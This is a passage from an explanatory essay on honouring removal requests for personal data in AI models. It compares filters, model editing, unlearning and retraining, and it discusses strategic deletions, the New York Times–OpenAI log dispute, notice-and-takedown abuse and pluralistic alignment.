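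### When silence is enough

A good reply in defense of suppression is that a landlord who reads about the conviction can harm Lind, but a pattern of weights that never leads to an answer probably cannot. Delisting works on the same principle. Yoon and colleagues accept that keeping information out of a model's answers is often sufficient when a request concerns only those answers. Ren and colleagues also question whether complete removal is always necessary. Suppression can serve a requester better than retraining, because it can block a fact that the model would otherwise learn from another source or guess.

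The reply is weaker in three situations. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. If the information could put someone in danger, such as the new address of a person hiding from a violent former partner, even a rare leak may be too much. And if the complaint is that a company trained a model on someone's medical records without consent, stopping the model from revealing them doesn't address it. Bogen and colleagues note that deleting the data can be the right remedy for a lack of consent even if the model can still make inferences about the person.

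### What each method offers

| Method | What the requester gets | What it can cost others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | A new model without any influence from the documents that the developer found and deleted | A very large expense, and the loss of anything else the documents taught |
| Approximate unlearning | A smaller chance that the information appears, without proof that it has gone | Worse answers about related people and, to a lesser extent, about unrelated topics |
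| Editing | A specific change, such as "art" in place of an artist's style | Changes to similar people or styles, especially those not on a preservation list |
| Filter | A quick block in one product | Interrupted answers for namesakes and for users with a good reason to ask |

The best choice depends on the complaint. Editing suits Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who needed ChatGPT's false story about him corrected. The developer would still have to test the edit with many phrasings and check whether it changed the model's answers about people with similar names. An illustrator who objects to unpaid training has a better case for having their work excluded from the next model's training data than for an edit to the current model, because the edit could distort how the model represents other illustrators' work.

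For Lind, a filter that detects the name together with the conviction is probably the most proportionate choice, provided that it can tell Lind from the dentist. Regulators may not accept it as erasure, and Grasshoff and colleagues see little role for filters except as emergency measures when everything else is disproportionate. But a filter leaves the rest of the model's knowledge intact, and the company can switch it off the same day if Lind starts selling investments. If the company had made the model unlearn the trial report instead, it might have to train the model on the report again, which might not repair the damage to the model's knowledge of other people.

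## What happens when very many people ask?

If a company changed its model for Lind, other people would expect the same. Google received nearly 500 delisting requests a day in 2024. If an AI company received a tenth as many and changed its model's weights for each one, it would make about 18,000 changes a year. The best-known editing methods fail after far fewer edits. Newer methods can handle many more, but some deletions harm other people even when done perfectly.

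### Small shifts add up

Model editing changes a few selected weights to alter a single fact. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat part of the model as a table of keys and values. The name "Mara Lind" produces a list of numbers called a key, and a matrix of weights, W, turns the key into a value that carries facts about Lind. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give ROME's update in the following form, where k₁ is Lind's key and v₁ is the value that the developer wants instead:

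```
W_new = W + (v₁ − W k₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁)
```

Multiplying W_new by Lind's key, k₁, gives exactly v₁, so the edit works for Lind. Multiplying it by another person's key, k₂, gives that person's old value plus a fraction of Lind's edit. The fraction is k₁ᵀk₂ / k₁ᵀk₁, which is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular. For the dentist who shares Lind's name, it could be close to 1.

Suppose the fraction is 0.02 for a typical stranger. One edit then moves the stranger's value by 2% of the edit's size, which probably changes no answers. After 1,000 edits of equal size in unrelated directions, the shifts partly cancel and total about √1000 × 2%, or 63% of one edit's size. If the shifts were all in the same direction, they would total 20 times one edit's size.

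Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, inserted false statements, such as a wrong twin city for Porto, one at a time into two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. With the editing method ROME, nearly every edit succeeded at first, but the models gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier ones and fail the language tasks, and later edits failed too.

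Some of these edits ruined even a previously unedited model, so accumulation alone does not explain ROME's sudden failures. With MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, no single edit ruined the model, but it still broke down after about 1,400 edits, roughly the number of delisting requests Google receives in three days.

The same problem occurs in image models. In the example of the three painters, erasing Ada's style removed most of Cleo's washes but left her soft edges alone. If Ben also asks for erasure and nobody is on the preservation list, the same formula changes Cleo's style from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.12, −0.25). She also loses more than half of her soft edges, and her style falls to 28% of its original strength. Real image models have many more dimensions, so more styles can be erased before this happens.

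### Methods that last longer

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a way to protect other facts. The developer collects the keys of a sample of facts to preserve and restricts every edit to directions perpendicular to all of them, called the null space. The fraction in the calculation above is then zero for these keys, however many edits follow. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts. But a score for leaving similar subjects alone fell from 89.5 to 67.9, so the protection did not extend to all of them. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that a finite sample gives only an approximate null space, and that the resulting leak grows as edits accumulate.

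Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000, the most AlphaEdit's developers had tried. After 5,000, the new answer was more likely than the old one for only 49% of the edited facts in Llama 3 8B, which is about chance. By 10,000, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it had also become worse at deciding which dangerous requests to refuse. GPT-J's edits mostly recovered by 10,000, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real. AlphaEdit hardly worked on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because they have a different internal structure.

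Researchers have since reported much longer runs of edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) made 10,000 edits and found that its method preserved knowledge, mathematics and coding better than AlphaEdit. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reached 20,877 edits without a collapse in language skills, whereas with the older methods it tested, including AlphaEdit, those skills typically fell to near zero within 4,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reached 20,000 edits and found that under other methods the earliest edits were particularly likely to fail, which would be unfair to the people who asked first.

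*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest number of edits, two million, of which 81% to 83% succeeded, depending on the model. For each fact, the method reads the model's internal state and calculates which change would produce the new answer. It then rescales both using running averages over all the edits so far, so that no single edit is unusually large. Without this rescaling, the success rate over 20,000 edits fell from 84% to 36%. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested a related method on 500,000 edits, a scale at which most other methods collapsed or needed too much computation.

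These results are a great improvement, but they do not show that a company could grant two million removal requests. At UltraEdit's success rate, more than 300,000 of the requests would fail. Gu and colleagues found the model's general abilities almost unchanged after 20,000 edits, but they acknowledge that they did not check them after two million. Their main test measures side effects with unrelated questions, which would probably miss damage to the model's answers about a requester's relatives or namesakes. The test also replaces one answer with another, while Lind wants the model to give no answer about the conviction.

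### Rebuilding in batches

A company could instead rebuild the model without the deleted data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how to do this exactly, if the developer prepared for it before training. During training, the program logs the documents, random numbers and other settings it uses at each step, and saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. To delete a document, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before the program first used that document and repeats the rest of the training with a blank in its place. In a test on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the rebuilt model matched those from a separate run that gave the deleted documents no weight.

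The log took only 4.1 megabytes, but one checkpoint took 11.1 gigabytes, and a developer needs several. Abdullah X doesn't give a total. Checkpoints from after the restart are also influenced by the deleted document, so the developer would have to replace them before the next request. Abdullah X tested only single deletions, not a series.

Computing time is probably a bigger obstacle. If the affected documents are in m random places in the training, the developer has to repeat about m/(m+1) of it on average, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first of them. That is half the training for one document, 92% for a dozen copies of the report on Lind's trial, and 99.5% for 203 documents. When Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the documents, repeating the training took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original.

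Once twenty people have asked, two hundred more add very little to the cost, so a company has a strong reason to handle requests in batches. But this makes people wait. If a company rebuilds its model every 90 days and requests arrive evenly, the average wait is 45 days, plus the time rebuilding takes. Two thirds wait more than 30 days.

The GDPR usually gives an organisation one month to tell someone what it has done about their request, with up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous. A company could reply within the month that it will remove the data in its next rebuild, but the law also requires erasure without undue delay. Rebuilding every 30 days would cut the average wait to 15 days at three times the cost.

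A filter can handle requests during the wait because it takes effect the same day. The company that receives a tenth as many requests as Google would have about 4,400 names on its list by the end of each 90-day period. If it relied on the filter and never rebuilt the model, the list would only grow.

### A longer list blocks more namesakes

In an imaginary city of a million people, half have a name that nobody else there has. The other half share 5,000 common names, with 100 people to each name. Everyone is equally likely to ask for removal, and the filter blocks a name as soon as one person who has it asks.

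| Share of people who ask | Requests | Blocked people who did not ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 47,100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 312,000 |

When 1% of the city's residents ask for removal, the filter blocks nearly a third of all residents. The number of bystanders blocked per request falls from 49 to 31, but only because many requesters' names are already on the list.

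Real names are less neatly distributed, and a filter that blocked "Mara Lind" only when it appeared with "fraud" would not affect most of these people. Blocking whole names, as ChatGPT did in 2024, is tolerable for half a dozen people with unusual names but would be unworkable as the standard response to thousands of requests.

### Who asks, and what they know

Researchers usually test unlearning by deleting data at random. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that real requests will depend on what people want, whom they know and how they see the model behave. They call requesters individual when each knows only their own data and what they can learn from the model, like patients in a study who never learn one another's names. Collective requesters know the whole training set, or act through a body that does. In one of their examples,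 a guild of romance novelists votes on whether all its members should withdraw their books.

Requesters also differ in whether they are adaptive, meaning they can respond to earlier deletions. For example, Alice tries a chatbot and sees no problem, but after several updates it starts repeating her personal information, so she asks for deletion. Nonadaptive requesters have to choose once, after seeing only the first version of the model.

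Cianfarani and Cohen ask how inaccurate each type of requester could make the model if they tried to do as much damage as possible. They imagine a population divided into groups, each with one correct label for the model to learn. The model labels a group correctly if the training data contains at least one example from it. Otherwise it guesses and is wrong half the time. The company retrains the model from scratch after every deletion, so a deletion reduces accuracy only if it removes the last example of a group.

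Suppose there are two groups, each half of the population. The training data contains N examples on average, half from each group, and the requester may delete N/2. When N is large, each group is about equally likely to be just small enough to delete completely or just too large, and the requester can almost never delete both. Deleting one group makes the model wrong about half of the people half of the time, so its error rises by 1/4. A collective requester knows which group is smaller, but an individual requester has to pick one blindly. Four cases are equally likely:

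| First group | Second group | Average error, collective | Average error, individual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small enough | Small enough | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Small enough | Too large | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Too large | Small enough | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Too large | Too large | 0 | 0 |

The average damage across the four cases is 3/16 for the collective requester and 1/8 for the individual one, so collective requesters can do 1.5 times as much damage in this example. The ratio may be higher in other examples.

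Requesters benefit less from being able to respond to earlier deletions. A collective requester gains nothing, because the final retrained model depends only on which examples are missing, so the requester can work out the best choice at the start. An individual requester gains a little, because deleting a whole group reveals how large it was, and so how many deletions remain for the next one. Cianfarani and Cohen used a computer search to find an example with three groups in which this raised the damage by a factor of about 1.064. They do not establish how much larger this advantage could be in other examples.

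They also ran experiments with 25,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. They deleted 9,000 in batches of 1,000 and retrained the model after each batch. To choose the most damaging photographs, they estimated each one's Shapley value, its average contribution to the model's accuracy across all possible subsets of the training data.

| Order of deletion | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
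| --- | --- |
| Random | 83.2% |
| Most valuable first, ranked once | 81.6% |
| Most valuable first, ranked again along the way | 62.7% |

The original model was roughly 88% accurate, so randomly deleting more than a third of the data did modest harm, while a well-informed and responsive campaign did a lot of harm. This is compatible with the proof that collective requesters gain nothing by responding, because the proof concerns a perfect strategy, whereas Shapley values are a rule of thumb that benefits from updating. A version of the ranking for individual requesters did less damage than random deletion, probably because its estimates were poor, so the experiments are weak evidence about how much collective knowledge matters.

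The unlearning method also made a large difference. Accuracy hardly fell with SCRUB, an approximate method that adjusts the finished model. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods may resist strategic requests better. That would be good for users, but it may also mean that SCRUB removes less. If retraining without certain photographs makes a model much less accurate and using SCRUB to remove them does not, the SCRUB model may still be benefiting from those photographs.

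Several assumptions limit how far these results apply to real requests. The proofs concern a very simple task, and the experiments use one type of model and one dataset. Most people who ask for deletion want privacy or payment and aren't trying to make the model worse. The company in the experiments does nothing to defend itself, although it could collect new data to replace what it lost. A language model has so much training data that few campaigns could remove a third of it. The theory is most relevant to subjects with a handful of sources, such as a small town's history, where a few people acting together could remove them all.

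### How other people's deletions expose Bob

In Cianfarani and Cohen's most troubling example, a company plans to publish a model's weights, but first lets the public try the model and request deletions. Bob finds that the model does not repeat his personal information, so he makes no request. The company then carries out everyone else's deletions and publishes the resulting model, which now repeats Bob's information. Unlike Alice, who could still have asked for deletion at that point, Bob is too late, because anyone may already have downloaded the weights.

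The example is invented, but Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in experiments for *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular image was in the training data. Their attack, set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images from outside the training data, identified 1.5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The most exposed images were mostly unusual ones. When the 5,000 most exposed were left out of the count, the attack identified only 0.1% of the rest, so retraining without those 5,000 should have made the model about 15 times as private. But after they removed the images and retrained, the attack identified 0.6% of those that remained. Removing one layer of exposed images had exposed another, which is the onion effect of the title.

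The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations, including chance, duplicate images and the smaller dataset. Removing 5,000 random images made almost no difference to the attack, so the effect depended on which images were removed. Similar unusual images seem to protect one another from the attack. For one image, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. Even images that were almost perfectly safe at first could become more exposed.

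This makes Bob's story plausible but doesn't fully confirm it. The attack reveals that an image was in the training data, not what it shows, although that can still be serious if the data came from patients with a particular illness. Carlini and colleagues also chose the deletions for their effect, and ordinary requests would rarely involve exactly the images whose deletion has that effect. This might happen more often among people with similar data and similar reasons to ask, such as relatives or patients of one clinic.

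### Small groups lose the most

Uneven requests can also make a model worse for people who never asked for anything. In Cianfarani and Cohen's model, removing every example of a group that makes up 1% of the population raises the error for members of that group from zero to 50%. The overall error rises by half a percentage point, so a company that checks only average accuracy would barely notice.

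Random deletion rarely causes this. If a company deletes 36% of its data at random, a group with three examples has about a 5% chance of disappearing, and a group with ten has about a 0.004% chance. But requests may be far from random. If a government starts persecuting a small religious community, many members will have the same good reason to ask for deletion, and the training data could soon contain very little about the community except what outsiders have written. Cianfarani and Cohen cite several studies of how fairness changes when requests come disproportionately from minority or majority groups. At least in the simple model, the unlearning method is not at fault, because the company retrains from scratch every time.

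### What better methods can solve

Editing will probably continue to improve. Researchers can fill the main gap in the evidence by testing a model's general abilities and its knowledge of closely related facts after hundreds of thousands of edits. Faster retraining would shorten the wait. A developer could also put the documents most likely to attract requests, such as court reports about private individuals, near the end of training, so that deleting them requires repeating less of the training.

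Better training methods, such as differential privacy, can also help Bob. Differential privacy strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model, whatever else is in the data, so other people's deletions could not expose him much. Carlini and colleagues note that a strong guarantee usually makes the model less accurate, and that for some kinds of data a model has to memorise rare examples to be accurate at all. Some of the lost accuracy would therefore affect small groups, whose examples are almost always rare.

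Better techniques help the dentist less, because even a very precise edit or filter needs details that tell the two Mara Linds apart. No method can remove everything a community's members wrote about it and also keep what only they knew. The company could look for willing new contributors, but there may be none.

A company can at least avoid putting people in Bob's position unnecessarily by testing the new model for newly exposed information after a batch of deletions and letting people ask again before it publishes the weights. But each further round might expose somebody else, so the company would eventually have to stop and accept some risk to the people who remain.

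## Who speaks for keeping information, and how are abusive requests caught?

Mara Lind can use a form to ask OpenAI to remove the conviction from ChatGPT's answers, but the fraud victim and the newspaper have no form for asking OpenAI to keep it. Google, Anthropic and Meta invite similar requests about their chatbots, and no major AI company has announced that it tells publishers when it approves one or that it hears objections from anyone else. A company that hears only one side may never learn that Lind now manages other people's pensions, or that someone else sent the form in her name.

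### Who wants information kept?

Victims and historians are the obvious people to argue for keeping information, but they can disagree. When Canada compensated Indigenous people for abuse they had suffered as children in residential schools, about 38,000 of them described it in confidential claims. A national research centre wanted to keep the records as evidence of what had happened. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017) that officials should destroy each record after 15 years unless the survivor chose to preserve it. The Court accepted that claimants who had died without having that choice might have wanted their records kept, but thought it worse to expose testimony that most claimants had expected to stay private. That is a good reason to make destruction the default when people spoke in confidence, but it doesn't help Lind, whom a court convicted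 in public.

Wikipedia's volunteers and the charity behind it, the Wikimedia Foundation, usually favour keeping information. The Foundation's first transparency report (2014) counted 304 requests to alter or remove content over two years, and the Foundation granted none. It generally refers people to the volunteers who write the articles, so some of the 304 requests may still have led to corrections. These refusals affect AI companies because developers train models on Wikipedia, so a fact that stays in an article can reappear in the next model. The Foundation partly agrees with AI companies on copyright. In a brief supporting neither side in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, it agreed that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Foundation also argued that fetching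 web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not fair use.

Some newspapers now review their old crime stories without waiting for a court order like the one in *Hurbain v. Belgium*. Cleveland.com, in Ohio, began taking requests in 2018 and removes names from stories about minor, non-violent offences. The Boston Globe started its Fresh Start programme in 2021. A committee of its journalists can update a story, remove a name or keep the story out of search results. Both papers are more reluctant when the crime was serious or the person held public office.

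These programmes have an advantage over a chatbot company's form, because an editor can look up what happened after the trial and has a professional reason to defend the archive. A change at the source can also affect many future models. But the victim may never learn that the newspaper has changed the story, and a copy kept by somebody else may then be the only evidence of what the paper first printed.

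### Publishers against the archive

The Internet Archive, a non-profit, runs the largest collection of such copies, the Wayback Machine. The digital rights group EFF points out that newspapers edit and delete articles, sometimes without telling readers, and that the Archive is often the only place to see the changes. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes the editor of a local newsletter in New York State who relies on old articles from newspapers that have closed. More than 200 journalists signed a petition supporting the Archive.

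Many publishers block the Internet Archive's crawler because they fear that AI companies will use the Wayback Machine to get articles the publishers have withheld from them. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cites a count of 241 news sites in nine countries, and by June 2026 the number of local outlets alone had reached 340. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* reports that The New York Times told Nieman Lab the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others "unfettered access" to the newspaper's work without permission.

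Techdirt replies that publishers are sacrificing the historical record over a possible harm they haven't proven. Their fear that AI developers will get news text through the Internet Archive has some basis, however. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* mentions a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Archive in major AI training sets. The analysis shows that developers have obtained data this way, but not how much news text they got or whether they still can. The Internet Archive says it limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for new scraping patterns.

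If publishers respond to this uncertainty by blocking the Archive's crawler entirely, an article that nobody archives today may be gone by the time the lawsuits over AI training end. The Guardian's approach does less damage. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the newspaper lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Archive's API and the Wayback Machine's public pages. The copies can then survive, although ordinary readers can't access them for now.

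### The chats that users had deleted

Early in 2025, months before it blocked the Archive, The New York Times asked a court to make OpenAI keep other people's conversations with ChatGPT. The newspaper had sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. They wanted OpenAI to preserve its output logs, the records of what ChatGPT wrote, so that they could show how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

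In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. In its later replies, OpenAI did not say whether it had done so or would. On May 13, Wang then ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to erase (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

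Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, told users in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order applied to ChatGPT's free version, its Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and most businesses connecting through OpenAI's API, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions. None of the affected users had been a party to the lawsuit. Two tried to join it, according to Slashdot. Wang rejected the first user's request because he was acting for his company without a lawyer. She also rejected the request of the second, who sometimes gave ChatGPT highly sensitive information and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program".

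District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference is reasonable for some users, but people also delete chats about their illnesses, divorces and neighbours. If someone had asked ChatGPT about Lind, then reconsidered and deleted the chat, the order would have required OpenAI to keep it.

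The two sides agreed to end the arrangement that autumn. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume normal deletion from September 26. The company had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 websites the newspapers had listed, wherever the users were. Lightcap wrote that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data and that OpenAI was not giving it to the newspapers at that time.

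The newspapers also wanted to read a sample of ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspapers first demanded 1.4 billion. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that in January 2026 Judge Stein confirmed that OpenAI had to hand over 20 million, rejecting its argument that this would invade users' privacy. OpenAI had already produced a version with more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the data unusable. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it added a filter against reproducing books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

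In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample as a result (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to MLex (2026), OpenAI accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history". Rijo reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use.

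In this dispute, the people who wanted deletion went unheard. The newspapers had lawyers, while the users depended on OpenAI, which happened to share their interest in keeping the logs from the newspapers. The newspapers did have a serious claim, since nobody can use deleted logs to prove what ChatGPT wrote. Wang's original suggestion to anonymise the deleted chats would have respected both interests better, if OpenAI could have done it without spoiling the evidence.

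### Telling the other side

United States copyright law has a procedure for hearing from people whose material a company removes. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, it works like this when somebody complains about a video on a hosting site:

1. The complainant sends a notice that identifies the work and the video, and states under penalty of perjury that they may act for the copyright owner.
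2. The site removes the video promptly, because it could otherwise become liable for the infringement.
3. The site tells the person who posted it.
4. That person can send a counter-notice, swearing that they believe the removal was a mistake.
5. The site forwards the counter-notice and restores the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court.

The site doesn't have to decide who is right, which helps when it has thousands of notices to handle. But the video is offline in the meantime. To contest the removal, the person who posted it must disclose their name and address to the complainant and accept that a US court can hear the case, and many people with a good defence would rather lose the video. Search engines have no equivalent duty to tell a website that they have removed a link to it.

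The procedure doesn't work well for a chatbot that answers from its weights, because nobody "posted" the sentence about Lind's conviction. A company could notify the newspaper if ChatGPT had fetched its report from the web, but not a future investor whom the report might have warned. Telling the newspaper could also hurt Lind, and Sweden's data protection authority took action against Google because of this kind of harm.

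Google used to tell websites which of their pages it had delisted. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2020) objected that a site's owner could then move the page to a new address, where Google would list it again. It also thought that Google's warning about the notices might discourage people from making requests. In March 2020 the authority fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million. According to the law firm alliance Ius Laboris, 50 million of this was for the notices and the rest for failing to delist properly. The decision still allowed Google to notify a site if the requester asked it to, according to the original Swedish text, issued under the authority's former name, Datainspektionen.

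The authority's worry was realistic. *Publishers rebel against Google's hidden results* describes British local news sites that publicised the removal of their stories and drew thousands of readers back to them. In another case from 2014, a person had a 2002 story delisted, and a new article about the delisting brought the matter up again. Fortune (2014) observed that the person would have to file a second request to get rid of the new article.

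Google answered that its notices allowed websites to expose fraudulent requests. According to Edvardsen's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*, the Stockholm court found this hard to understand because Google sent the notices only after removing the link. That reasoning is unconvincing, because a mistake is still worth correcting after removal, and Google had told European regulators in 2014 that information from website owners had led it to restore some results. The court was more convincing when it said that Google had already weighed the public's interest before delisting, and that a notice could then undo the protection Google had granted. The court counted up to 5,690 people whom the practice might have affected.

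A higher court left the fine at 50 million kronor, and Google changed its practice worldwide. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reports that Google now tells publishers that a removal has happened but not the page's address. Techdirt's *Thanks To Swedish Court Ruling, Google No Longer Notifying Publishers* argues that this ends the only real check on bogus requests. That is an exaggeration, since Google still examines each request, but the company has lost its best source of contrary evidence.

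Europe's regulators accepted in their 2014 guidelines that a search engine might contact the publisher before deciding a particularly difficult case. This would expose far fewer people than notifying publishers of every delisting, and the publisher's answer would arrive in time to affect the decision. An AI company could ask the newspaper whether its report of the trial was accurate without saying who had asked for removal, although the newspaper would probably guess.

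### How people abuse removal requests

The best evidence of abuse comes from copyright, because Lumen, a research project at Harvard University, collects the removal notices that Google and other companies receive. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample drawn from 108 million requests, most of them about Google's search results. About 4% of the sampled requests targeted material that plainly did not match the copyright owner's work, and there was some reason to question the validity of nearly a third. Many of these were probably mistakes by automated systems, so the figures are a better measure of how often requests are wrong than of how often people lie.

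Some notices are clearly dishonest. In 2022 the Lumen researcher Shreya Tewari reported on more than 30,000 notices that seemed to follow one method. Someone copies an unwelcome news article onto a new blog, gives the copy an earlier date than the original and then accuses the newspaper of copying the blog. A reviewer who compares only the two pages will find identical text and an earlier date on the copy. In 2023 Google sued two men whom it accused of using at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, apparently to remove competitors' shops from its search results.

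Other people pay a company to do this for them. In February 2023 Forbidden Stories, a journalists' network, published an investigation of the Spanish reputation firm Eliminalia based on nearly 50,000 leaked internal documents. The documents listed about 1,500 clients, some of whom had been accused of serious crimes. The journalists found that the firm sent false copyright complaints, impersonated European officials when writing to websites, and filled hundreds of fake news sites with flattering articles to push real reports down the search results. A chatbot that searches the web may also repeat the flattering articles, and a model trained on them may learn from them.

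No major AI company has published a count of fraudulent removal requests, so outsiders don't know whether such requests are as common there as at Google. But someone who wants a true report of a fraud removed has as much reason to deceive OpenAI as to deceive Google.

### What an identity check can and cannot do

Impersonation is the easiest kind of abuse to prevent. For *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur wrote to 150 organisations in the name of his co-author, Casey Knerr, with her agreement, and asked for her personal data under European privacy law. Of the 83 that held any, 24% sent it without properly checking who he was. A few deleted her data, although he had only asked to see it. The test used only one woman's name, but it shows that a false request can lead to either disclosure or deletion.

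OpenAI's demand for proof of identity is a sensible response, but it requires people who are worried about the company's use of their personal data to send it more. A person hiding from a violent former partner may not want to put a current address in another database, and some people have no government document or have one in a former name. The GDPR lets an organisation ask for extra information when it has reasonable doubts about a requester's identity, but this does not give it a right to collect everyone's passport.

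An identity document also doesn't show that a request is accurate or complete. The dentist has a genuine card with the name Mara Lind and could use it to request the removal of "false" claims about a fraud conviction. Lind could use an equally genuine card and not mention the new job in finance. The table compares an identity check with two other safeguards: asking the publisher and keeping a public collection of requests like Lumen's.

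| Abuse | Identity check | Question to the publisher | Public collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger poses as Lind | Usually catches it | Might catch it | Unlikely to catch it |
| Lind hides a relevant fact | Misses it | Might catch it | Unlikely to catch it |
| A fake author claims the newspaper's report | Catches it only if the name is false | Usually catches it | Can reveal a pattern |

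A public collection of requests works much better for copyright than for privacy, because a searchable record of Lind's request would publicize the conviction. A company could let independent researchers examine privacy requests in confidence, as long as they didn't publish the names.

Checks should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. If OpenAI wrongly adds a filter, it can remove it the same day, so a confirmation through an email address on the requester's own website may be enough. A request to change the weights needs a stricter check, because the company may be unable to restore what it removed. Requests from representatives also need a check on their authority, but a reputation firm that really was hired by its client would pass even if its claims are false. To catch false claims, somebody still has to read the firm's evidence and ask the newspaper whether the claims are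 true.

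## How should opposed requests be decided?

Suppose OpenAI has confirmed Mara Lind's identity, asked the newspaper about its report of the trial and heard from the victim. Everyone has told the truth, but they want incompatible things. More checking will not resolve the conflict, so the company has to decide whose interest matters more.

AI researchers have mostly studied disagreement across whole populations. Their methods can help a company choose a general policy on old convictions, but philosophers and constitutional lawyers have more to say about how to decide one person's case.

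### Models for people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment aims to serve people who hold different values, whereas developers usually train chatbots to give answers that people like on average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralistic alignment.

An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views that the public finds acceptable.) Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If a user asked whether society should forget old crimes, such a model would set out the main positions, including those of people who never use chatbots. It could not do the same for Lind, because nobody disputes the conviction,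 only whether the model should mention it, and even an answer such as "some people want Lind's fraud conviction forgotten" mentions it.

Someone, normally the user, selects the viewpoint that a steerable model takes on, such as a religious tradition or a school of philosophy. A journalist could have the model answer like a crime reporter, but Lind cannot have it answer like a privacy lawyer because Lind is not in the chat. The developer could fix one viewpoint for everyone, but would then have to choose between Lind and the victim, which is the original problem.

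A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it. Non-users can belong to that population, but matching its views protects secrets poorly. If only 5% of people would mention the conviction when asked who Lind is, the model would mention it in 5% of chats. After 50 users had asked, the chance that at least one had read about it would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

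Another question is whose views a general product like ChatGPT should match. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) refers to the preferences of "the people a model is intended to serve". Read narrowly, that phrase excludes Lind, because the model describes Lind to other people but does nothing for Lind.

### Voting on a policy

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from a wider group, everyone the system will affect. They want developers to use social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. No company can ask everyone, so it could consult a representative sample, as a citizens' assembly does, or let people elect or appoint representatives. Small children, whose preferences are hard to find out, might need somebody to speak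 for them, and the same could apply to the dead.

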